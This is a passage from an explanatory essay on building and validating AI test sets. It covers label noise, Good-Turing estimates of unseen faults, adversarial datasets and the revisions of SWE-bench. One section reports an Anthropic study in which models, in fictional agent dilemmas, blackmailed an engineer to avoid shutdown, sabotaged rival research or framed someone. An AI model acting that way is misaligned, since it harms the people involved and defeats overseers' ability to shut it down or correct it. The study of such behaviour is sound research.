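All these results assume that every case has a correct label. Suppose annotators disagree so much about 20% of cases that those labels are as random as coin tosses. In a set of 1,000 cases, 200 have random labels, and any model gets about 100 of them wrong by chance. With ε = 0.1, it may also get 100 of the 800 clear cases wrong. Half of the collected errors then have random labels, and mixing the errors equally with the original data raises the share of randomly labeled cases from 20% to 35% in one round.

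Better models make the drift worse. With ε = 0.01, a model misses only about 10 clear cases, so cases with random labels make up 100 of its 110 errors and, after mixing, 55% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the share of random labels is larger than ε, these cases remain a substantial part of the data for a number of rounds that grows with the ratio of that share to ε. Developers who train on these data neglect the clear cases, and a score on the data largely measures agreement with arbitrary labels.

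### What the theory leaves out

The theory covers a model's error on a fixed distribution. It doesn't address whether a score on the growing dataset is a valid measure, and there is good reason to doubt that it is. Suppose the first model gets 10% of target cases wrong, and the second gets 10% of the mixed data wrong. The second model's error on the target could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, depending on which half of the mix contains its mistakes. From the 10% score alone, a user couldn't tell whether the second model is much better than the first or makes twice as many errors.

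The target distribution is also an assumption. If the refund shop had chosen requests with order numbers as its target, it could have run the loop until almost no errors remained and still deployed the wrong agent.

### Estimating the faults nobody has seen

In practice, reviewers see only a sample of a model's errors, and they usually stop reading when new types of fault stop appearing. The Good-Turing method estimates how much they have missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

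A team can estimate the share of future interactions that will show a new type of fault by dividing the number of types that appear exactly once in its sample by the number of interactions in the sample. If it reads 200 interactions, each with at most one type of fault, and 12 types appear exactly once, then about 12/200, or 6%, of future interactions should show a new type.

Of the 200 interactions, 12 have a fault that appears in none of the others. Each of these faults would be new to someone who had read only the other 199 interactions. If the next interaction resembles these 200, its chance of showing a new fault is therefore about 12 in 200, or 6%. Interactions without a fault count as one very common type, so they don't affect the 12.

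The 6% is a share of interactions and doesn't show how many unseen types there are. Chao1, a related formula from ecology, estimates that number by also using the number of types seen exactly twice. If there are 6 of those, the estimate is about 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 unseen types, with an average frequency of half a percent.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology to software testing, using them on fuzzers, programs that feed other programs huge numbers of random inputs to make them crash. Instead of species, Böhme counted the different paths that an input can take through the code. After 12 hours of fuzzing an image-handling program, 447 paths had occurred exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After another 12 hours, the estimate was below 1 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crash,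 and a crash would have counted as a new path, so the estimate was also an upper bound on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. Ordinary test reports give no such bound and only record that no crash has occurred so far.

The estimate rests on several assumptions, and development teams often break them:

- The frequencies of the types must stay roughly the same, which fails if users or the product change while the team is reading.
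- Each interaction must show only one type. Böhme describes a separate model for inputs that can belong to several.
- The team must not choose what to read next on the basis of what it has found.
- The results apply only to inputs that the method of sampling can reach. Böhme compares this to a light trap, which catches no insects that ignore light.

The rule against choosing what to read next matters most for teams that follow Husain and Shankar's advice to have an AI agent search for more instances of known faults. Suppose the agent finds a second example of each of the 12 types. No type now appears exactly once, so the estimate drops from 6% to zero, although the team has learned nothing about unseen faults. Böhme's fuzzer also adapted its search to what it had found. His estimates were still reasonably accurate over more than eight months of fuzzing time on six programs, but there were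 sudden jumps. Ten minutes into one run, a related formula predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the program's statements after five more minutes, but it reached 83.3%.

The result also depends on what counts as a type. If a reviewer splits a type with six instances, such as "wrong date", into six narrower types with one instance each, 18 types now appear once and the estimate rises from 6% to 9%. Merging types lowers it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a strong effect of this kind in data from wearable motion sensors. Classifying the data by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer types, about 95% of the data fell into types with fewer than five examples. They take this as a warning that most conditions of use have too little data. But the 95% figure is partly a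 product of the definitions, since with fine enough types every recording would be unique. A team can compare its estimates over time only if it keeps the types fixed.

A sample of 200 is also small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) guarantees that, with a probability of at least 1 − γ, an estimate from N independent samples is off by no more than 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N). For 200 interactions and 95% confidence, that is 36 percentage points, so the true share in the example could be anything up to 42%. This is the worst case, and the typical error is much smaller. Böhme gives a mean squared error below 1/N, which for 200 interactions means a typical error of less than about 7 points, but even that limit is larger than the estimate itself. The 6% estimate is a good reason for the team to keep reading, but it is weak evidence that one product has fewer hidden faults than another.

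### Hunting for bugs and sampling from use

Software engineers have long argued about a similar problem. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, distinguish debug testing from operational testing. In debug testing, testers look for failures by trying whatever they think is likely to break the program. In operational testing, they draw inputs at random, with the same frequencies as in real use, and see what fails. Writing tests from known failures is a form of debug testing.

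Only operational testing directly shows how often the program will fail in use. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance that 300 random uses would all succeed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A team that observes no failures in 300 random uses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The bound is about 3 divided by the number of failure-free uses, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 uses without a failure.

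Passing 300 old failure cases puts no bound on a product's failure rate in use. The team picked those cases because they had failed, then changed the product until they passed. A product that passes all 300 could fail on 20% of real requests or on 0.01%. Frankl and colleagues write that the rate at which testers find failures when searching for them "bears no necessary relation" to the failure rate in use. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, a single pass doesn't even show that the old failure is gone.

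Hunting has advantages, however. Suppose a program has one fault, which causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and each test the hunters choose has a 5% chance of triggering it. After 100 tests, they have a 99.4% chance of having found the fault (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). With 100 random uses, the chance is under 10%. In the model that Frankl and colleagues use, hunting does better with a single fault whenever a test is more likely to trigger the fault than an ordinary use is. Hunting may also be the only practical way to find very rare faults.

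When a program has several faults, finding more failures doesn't always make it more reliable. In one example from Frankl and colleagues, a program has a big fault that causes failures in 1% of uses and five small ones that cause failures in 0.1% each, for a total of 1.5%. The testers can run six tests and want to bring the failure rate down to 1%. Skilled testers who aim one test at each fault have a 50% chance of triggering each small one, but only a 1% chance of triggering the big one. They have a 97% chance of finding at least one fault, compared with 9% for testers who try six random uses. But they have only a 4.1% chance of getting the failure rate down to 1%, compared with 5.8% for random testing, because the program still fails in 1.1% of uses even after they fix four small faults. Aiming at faults does leave a slightly lower failure rate on average (1.24% against 1.44%), so the better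 method depends on whether the team cares more about reaching 1% or about lowering the average.

Frankl and colleagues call the extreme version of this the debugger's nightmare, in which testers keep finding and fixing faults but users hardly notice any improvement. IBM's records from the 1980s suggest the danger is real. Ed Adams (1984) traced the failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products, and Cobb and Mills (1990) reprint his data in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. The two groups of faults that caused failures least often accounted for 61.6% of fixes but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see. The two groups that caused failures most often accounted for 1.4% of fixes and 53.7% of those failures.

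Cobb and Mills calculate from these figures that the next fix from usage-based testing would extend the time between failures about 21 times as much as the next fix from tests that try to cover all the code. The comparison assumes that coverage tests are as likely to find a rare fault as a common one. Cobb and Mills were also promoting a development method built on usage-based testing. Faults in AI products may not follow the same pattern as those in IBM's operating systems and compilers. Still, the data show that a count of fixed faults can be a poor measure of what users experience.

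Teams that count faults in real conversations before choosing what to fix, as Nurture Boss did, avoid much of this problem. The risk is greater for teams that collect test cases from memorable incidents or from people paid to break the model. These teams may still have good reasons for doing so. Frankl and colleagues measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure, but a fault that deletes a customer's records once in 100,000 uses deserves a test.

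### When extension could converge

The model of Frankl and colleagues also shows when adding tests for known failures would eventually work. Suppose a product has several types of fault, and type i causes a failure in a share pᵢ of uses. The team reads T random interactions, notices every failure and completely fixes every type it finds. The chance that the team misses type i is (1 − pᵢ)ᵀ, so the expected remaining failure rate is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵀ over all types. As T grows, this sum shrinks towards zero.

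It can shrink slowly. In this invented example, a product fails in 6% of uses, and common, uncommon and rare faults each cause a third of the failures.

| Random interactions read | One fault at 2% | Ten faults at 0.2% each | 100 faults at 0.02% each | Failure rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 500 | almost 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
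| 50,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The team has fixed every type of failure it has seen, so the remaining failure rate equals the share of uses that show an unseen type. The Good-Turing estimate gives that share from the sample alone, so the team can judge its progress without knowing the frequencies in the table.

This result depends on random sampling, but a weaker condition is enough for finding faults. If the team chooses its interactions in some other way and finds type i with probability dᵢ each time, the remaining failure rate is the sum of pᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ. This still goes to zero as T grows if every dᵢ is above zero. A type with dᵢ = 0 remains however many interactions the team reads, as happens with faults that users never report when a team reads only complaints. Random sampling prevents such blind spots among the recorded interactions, and a team needs it to know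 its failure rate.

The labels must also be correct, which gets harder to ensure as a product improves. The earlier grader catches 80% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. When 2% of conversations are bad, 75% of its flags are false alarms. Once the team has reduced the share of bad conversations to 0.2%, 97% of its flags are false alarms. If the team then turned every flag into a test case, almost all the new cases would be mislabelled, much like the drift towards coin tosses that Shirali and colleagues describe. The team can prevent this by having a person check each flagged case before it enters the suite.

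Fixes must cover the whole type of fault and must not create new faults. If a developer gets an assistant to handle "two weeks from now" by adding that phrase to its instructions, the test passes, but the assistant may still get "a fortnight from today" wrong. In that case, the type of fault remains nearly as frequent as before, though the test suite counts it as solved. New faults are just as serious. Cobb and Mills report that in most of the cases Adams traced, programmers had introduced the cause of a failure while trying to fix a different one. If each fix creates, on average, a new fault that causes failures as often as the one it removes, the failure rate never falls, no matter how long the suite becomes.

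Finally, use must be stable. Outside changes, such as the shop's decision to text customers their order numbers, alter the frequencies and may add new types. The product can also change how people use it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews the theory of models whose deployment affects the data that developers later use to retrain them. If the effect is weak enough and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved, repeated retraining settles at a stable point, and the distance to that point shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. If the effect is stronger, the process may never settle.

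A stable point is not necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data that a model helps to produce no longer contradict the model. Their theorems are about prediction models, but something similar can happen to a test suite. Customers who learn that an assistant can't change a delivery address stop asking it to. The requests disappear from the logs, reviewers find no new types of fault, and the Good-Turing estimate falls. The suite then matches current use, but the team can't tell from it that the assistant would be more useful if it could change addresses.

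If all these conditions hold, the suite will eventually contain every type of fault, but its pass rate still won't show how often the system fails in use. As with the refund suite, the team would have to weight the tests by how often each type of fault occurs in use, and estimating that requires a random sample of use. The team could also use that sample to measure the failure rate directly, without the suite.

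But each change to the product requires a new sample, since 300 uses of the old version without a failure don't rule out a new fault in the next one. Cobb and Mills reduce this extra testing by fitting a curve to the times between failures of successive versions and using it to predict the next interval. The prediction is accurate only if each version improves on the last by about the same factor.

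## Controlled experiments on tests written to defeat a model

Shirali and colleagues imagined annotators who could find every error a model makes. Real annotators find only some of the errors, and they choose where to look. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers ran such loops with real people, who wrote examples to fool language models far weaker than today's. Developers can use these examples to train models or to test them, and most of the experiments are about training. Their results don't carry over directly to testing, because examples that are useful for training can still make up a test that ranks models wrongly.

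### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

Two projects involving Facebook's AI researchers were among the first large attempts to build benchmarks from models' failures. The earlier one used natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads a passage and a sentence and decides whether the passage makes the sentence true, makes it false or does neither. By 2019 the best models got about 90% right on the standard tests, and Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) set out in *Adversarial NLI* to make a benchmark that would last longer.

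The researchers gave paid workers a passage and a target answer, such as "definitely correct", and asked for a sentence that fitted the answer but that the model would get wrong. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered that it might or might not be true. If the model answered correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Two other people checked each example the model got wrong, a third broke ties, and only confirmed errors went into the test sets. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new examples and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

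The models became harder to fool. In the first round, 18% of the sentences people wrote caused confirmed model errors, and this fell to 8% in the second round. The rate rose slightly in the third round, when Nie and colleagues added news, fiction and other new kinds of passage, but on Wikipedia passages it fell again, to 7%.

The test scores are harder to interpret. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 48.9% on the second-round test, where guessing would give 33%. A version trained and tested without the passages scored 46.3%. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign of the test's difficulty, but it also means a score in the high 40s was almost no evidence that a model could draw inferences from a passage.

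*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a web platform with four tasks: inference, question answering, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. Depending on the task, 33% to 44% of the collected examples were confirmed model errors. An adversarial inference example cost about $1 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for the older datasets, but Kiela and colleagues hoped the resulting tests would stay useful for longer. Facebook AI referred to benchmarks that "won't saturate" in its 2021 post introducing *Dynaboard*, an extension of the platform.

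Facebook later handed Dynabench to the industry consortium MLCommons, whose *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* page listed a "sustainable funding model for ongoing research" among the group's aims. Adversarial NLI stayed fairly difficult for models. Five years after its release, the largest models tested for *Lost in Inference* (2024) still scored no higher than 70% on it, though they did much better on the other inference benchmarks. Wrong or debatable labels can also keep scores low, but an expert who reviewed 1,500 of the examples for Nie and colleagues flagged only 3–4% of them.

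### Training on questions that fooled a model

Both projects reported that adversarial examples were good training data. Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data. Its score on first-round examples rose from 48% to 73%, and its scores on the standard tests hardly changed. After four rounds on Dynabench, a hate speech model scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests. But neither result isolates the effect of trying to fool a model, because the adversarial inference data also had longer passages than the ordinary data, and the hate speech project had no comparison group.

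Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, isolated the effect of writing questions to defeat a model by assigning 741 writers to groups at random. For each passage, which was the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, a writer wrote five questions whose answers were phrases in the text. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and a third saw no model. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage. Writers in the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question that the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

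The researchers also kept the training sets the same size. If three of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, for example, they put those three in one set. A second set got three questions picked at random from the same five, and a third got three from the group without a model. Each set contained about 11,300 questions. They did the same for ELECTRA, then trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on each set and repeated every run ten times.

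The researchers tested the resulting models on three older sets of adversarial questions and on 12 outside sets from sources such as biomedical papers, news stories and trivia quizzes. The table gives some of RoBERTa's scores, as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample from the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
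|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Adversarial, written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP (outside set, also adversarial) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Biomedical questions | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| News questions | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| Trivia questions | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions usually improved performance on other adversarial questions and reduced it on the rest. The harm was greater for BERT, which scored significantly higher on 9 of the 12 outside test sets when trained on ordinary questions instead, and by more than ten points on six of them. Combining the new questions with 23,100 older ones narrowed the gaps. On biomedical questions, adding the older questions raised BERT's score from 23.5% to 31.7% when the new questions were ones that had fooled it, and from 35.1% to 38.8% when they were ordinary.

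The random samples generally made better training data than the successful questions alone, so a team that discards the questions that failed to fool the model may be losing useful training data.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of questions against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that the benefits of writing against a model take longer to appear, so they collected 20 rounds of data for an inference task. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages. One group of workers saw no model, another wrote against a fixed model, and a third wrote against a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round.

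For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 sentences about the same ten passages without a model in the loop, and Wallace and colleagues removed 21 with unclear answers. Over the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. By round 20, the model trained on the third group's sentences did best, getting 84.4% correct. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter got about 79% correct. People scored 93.2%. A newer model trained on the same data also did best with the third group's sentences, though by a smaller margin (85.8% against 83.1%), so the sentences were useful for more than correcting the model they were written against.

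The two studies seem to disagree, although Kiela co-authored both. Much of the difference comes from the tests they used. Wallace and colleagues tested their models on passages for which each model had already seen about 700 training sentences. On two outside inference tests, the models from all three groups scored about the same, and no better than the model they had started from. So neither study found a general benefit on material from elsewhere, where Kaushik and colleagues found harm and Wallace and colleagues found no effect.

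Retraining the model may explain why the harm disappeared. Writers who face a fixed model can keep using a trick that works, but a retrained model learns the trick, so they have to find another. In the 20-round study, the sentences written against the retrained model were the most varied and those written against the fixed model the least. Retraining can't be the whole explanation, because by round 20 even the fixed-model data gave better results than ordinary data.

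The two results are therefore compatible, since a short period of adversarial writing can make a model worse at ordinary questions from new sources even if many rounds on a narrow subject can make it better at that subject. Wallace and colleagues hope that many rounds on many passages would make models robust in general, but ten passages are too few to show this. Progress had also begun to level off by round 20, though one experiment can't show whether this is related to the limit in Shirali and colleagues' three-round theorem.

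The narrow case is encouraging for a product team, because an apartment-leasing assistant deals with a limited subject and its developers can run many rounds. It is much less clear that the same approach would improve a general-purpose model.

### Testing with one model's errors

A test made only of questions that one model got wrong can rank models wrongly, even if its answer key is correct. Suppose models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 questions right and model C gets 850. A test builder keeps only the 100 questions that A got wrong. B gets 40 of these wrong, because it resembles A, while C misses only 15. On the new test, A scores 0%, B 60% and C 85%. C now ranks first, although it did worst on the original questions, and A and B are 60 points apart, although they tied.

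Something similar happened in Adversarial NLI. In the first round, workers tried to fool BERT, so it scored 0% on that round's test by design. RoBERTa, with the same training data, scored 47.6%. In the second round, workers tried to fool RoBERTa. After both models had trained on the first-round examples, RoBERTa beat BERT by more than four points on a standard inference test, but it scored only 19.3% on the second-round test, compared with BERT's 32.6%. This reversal shows how hard such a test is for the model it targets. It isn't evidence that BERT was the better model, because BERT was doing no better than guessing.

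Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models to examine the problem. Paying people to write questions to defeat each model would have been expensive, so they mostly filtered existing tests, as the makers of some commonsense benchmarks had done. Their filter trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this until few such questions remain. They used each of the 18 models to filter each of four tests, then compared how the models ranked on the resulting versions.

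Filtering made the tests harder, especially when the filter used a stronger model. On one inference test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. The rankings changed with the choice of filter, partly because of noise. When all the models score between 35% and 45%, close to the 33% they would get by guessing, a few questions can change the order. There was also a consistent bias against models that shared the filter's underlying model. Nearly all of them fell several places, and none rose.

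Five people had labelled each inference question, and they agreed less on the questions that survived stronger filters. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If many were mislabelled, the filter had raised the share of defective questions in the test, much as collecting a model's errors raises the share of random labels in the theory of Shirali and colleagues.

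The case for unfairness is strong for filtered tests but only suggestive for tests that people write. Phang and colleagues looked at Adversarial NLI and a question-answering set, and again the target models did worse than their general ability would suggest. However, only two of the 18 models had been targets, and stronger models still tended to score higher. They also judged the new rankings against those on the full tests, with no outside measure of which models were better, so they could show that the rankings disagreed but not that the original ones were valid.

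### The objection about lost coverage

Bowman, a co-author of that study, had already argued against adversarial tests on other grounds. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) wrote that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Such a test rewards models that are "different without being better", as model C was in the invented example. A developer could aim for this by avoiding the data on which the target model was trained. They also pointed out that a collection of failures leaves out skills that the task requires but the target model has already mastered. A later model could lose one of these skills without scoring lower.

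The randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues gives direct evidence of this narrowing. In matched sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of those written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 in a random sample of those written to fool BERT and 50 in the set that succeeded. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers asked about them less often, and keeping only the successful questions cut the number of "when" questions by more than half again. A test built from the successful questions would barely measure whether a new model could find a date.

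Kiela and colleagues answered the same worry in their paper on Dynabench, which came out in the same month as Bowman and Dahl's and doesn't mention it. They argued that the worst case matters more than the average once people rely on a system in critical settings. They also proposed several safeguards:

- Researchers should test each model on every round so far, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight, and on any good fixed test that exists.
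- Writers should work against a group of models with different designs, so that the examples depend less on the quirks of one.
- Projects should mix adversarial examples with ones collected in other ways, preferably from natural use.

Testing on every round protects against models that lose earlier fixes. It doesn't restore coverage of the skills Bowman and Dahl worried about, because no round tests a skill that every target model had from the start. Only examples from outside the loop can test those skills. Using several target models should reduce the bias against any one of them, but Kiela and colleagues concede that nobody can include models that don't exist yet.

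Both sides therefore want a representative fixed test, so they agree on more than their titles suggest. Bowman and Dahl would make it the main measure and add occasional competitions to see how hard it is to fool each of several systems. Because people try to fool every system, these competitions avoid the bias against a single target. Kiela and colleagues proposed a similar measure, the share of attempts in which people fool the model, but Nie and colleagues noted that these rates are comparable only if the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally hard.

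A representative test is also expensive to build when models are good. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand questions are enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 81%, but that distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Most of those questions would be easy for both models. Adversarial collection saves money by leaving out the easy questions, but this also reduces the test's coverage.

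### Training a model on cases like the test

In the experiments so far, training and testing were separate uses of the same examples. In practice, when developers find a failure with a test, they often train the next model to avoid it, which can change what the test measures. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using current methods and much larger models than the earlier experiments did.

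Their test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it works as an agent and could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging a competitor's research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model had behaved well. Training the model on these responses, which totaled 30 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), reduced the rate only to 15%. They then collected new responses in which the model discussed its values and explained why it was refusing. Training on these reduced the rate to 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

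The next experiment used material that looked much less like the test. In the "difficult advice" set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice rather than acting itself. Three million tokens of this produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas.

The main difference appeared in a separate automated audit, which looks for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results, whereas the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall result of the models compared. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

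Broad subject matter alone wasn't enough. Claude rewrote each response in the advice set to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to where it had started. The sets also differed in response quality, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance from the test. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which were designed around the test, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

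Anthropic wrote both the test and the audit, and the audit covers a limited set of situations. The researchers tried many training sets and kept those that did well on the test, so the test influenced the choice of even the advice set. Still, the pattern fits the rule Cronbach and Meehl took from Gulliksen, that coaching makes a test less valid if it raises the score without improving the real work.

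The same score can therefore mean different things for different models. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test, so the perfect score is better evidence that Opus behaves well elsewhere than that Haiku does. Sonnet 4.5 had the same direct training as Haiku and almost never blackmailed anyone on the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

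## Three years of revising one coding benchmark

SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, has a long public record of revision. Since 2023, researchers and companies have filtered its tasks, replaced them with new ones and repaired the replacements. Several times, people have counted the faults that remained after a revision, so we can examine whether those revisions reduced them.

### From a GitHub issue to a graded task

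*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A programmer who resolves an issue submits the changed code as a pull request, often with new tests. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and dropped every task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

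The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first group failed until the original programmer fixed the issue, while the second passed both before and after that fix and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch must pass every test in both groups. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

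Jimenez and colleagues considered it an advantage that a model could resolve an issue differently from the original programmer. But much of the later trouble arose because programmers write tests to check their own fixes. These tests may depend on a name or message that isn't in the issue, so a different but correct fix can fail them.

### Three reviewers for every task

In 2024 OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to review a random sample of 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), reviewers flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear issues. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks. In one of them, a user had noticed that a function ignored its "copy" option, but to pass, a patch had to issue a deprecation warning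 in the exact words that the project's programmers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on them, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Dropping hard tasks would also have raised the score, so OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty and found that scores had risen there too. This is good evidence that the review removed many tasks that no model could fairly have passed. It also removed some usable ones. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the kind of task that survived and 16% overall, it must have solved about 8% of the tasks that OpenAI discarded. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but preferred that to keeping bad tasks.

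The filter also narrowed what the benchmark covered. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that the filter removed loosely worded issues, which programmers meet every day and can often resolve once they have more context. Of the tasks that remained, 87% were bug fixes, about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half came from one project, the web framework Django. In Messick's terms, the benchmark left out much of the construct, and correcting its tests could not have changed that.

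Brand and Denain thought that the tasks themselves were mostly sound. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. They assumed a similar rate for tasks that only one or two systems had solved, which brought the total to 10%, and gave 5–10% as the likely range.

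### OpenAI's audit of Verified

By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. These make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit.

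The benchmark's 82 faulty tasks had little effect on scores while models were weak. GPT-4o failed 334 of the 500 tasks in 2024, so faulty tasks could account for at most a quarter of its failures. The leading model scores 80.9% and fails about 95 tasks, so faulty tasks could account for up to 86% of its failures. If no model could pass a faulty task, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading model would be within 14 tasks of it.

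OpenAI called a test narrow if it enforced details of one specific solution, and found such tests in 35.5% of the audited tasks. In one task, a user asked for pylint, a program that checks Python code, to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called "get_annotation" from the original programmer's solution, but the issue doesn't mention that name. A patch that solves the problem without defining "get_annotation" therefore fails before any test runs.

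Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for things the task description leaves out. For one task, the original programmer had fixed three bugs in a function of the mathematics library SymPy. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests check for all three fixes. Models often fixed that bug and failed because of the other two.

OpenAI also looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the description, original fix and tests for each task, and up to 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce those details. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes from memory. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the exact change the original programmer had made. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

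Memorization helps a model most on tasks with unfair tests. The tests for one Django task require an "edit_only" parameter that the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning stated that Django had added such a parameter around that version. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. A capable programmer new to Django would probably fail a task like this, so a pass is better evidence of what was in a model's training data than of how well it programs.

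OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder, an AI news site, saw a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of a company's rivals. But the published examples are easy to check and include OpenAI's own models. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, where it also still cites the estimate of 5–10%.

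### A replacement designed to avoid the old faults

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI built *SWE-Bench Pro* with a remedy for each known fault in the old benchmark. The old tasks were often trivial, and 161 of the 500 in Verified needed a change of only one or two lines. Every task in Pro needs a change of at least ten lines, and the average fix changes 107 lines in four files.

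Deng and colleagues tried to limit contamination by using public projects whose licences might deter companies from training on the code, and by buying private code from startups. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public and 276 use the startups' code. The other 858 stay secret so that researchers can later check whether models have overfitted to the public tasks.

To make the tests fairer, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests would call. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. The tests evidently still required a great deal that nobody could have worked out from the issue alone, so their fairness depended on how good the lists were.

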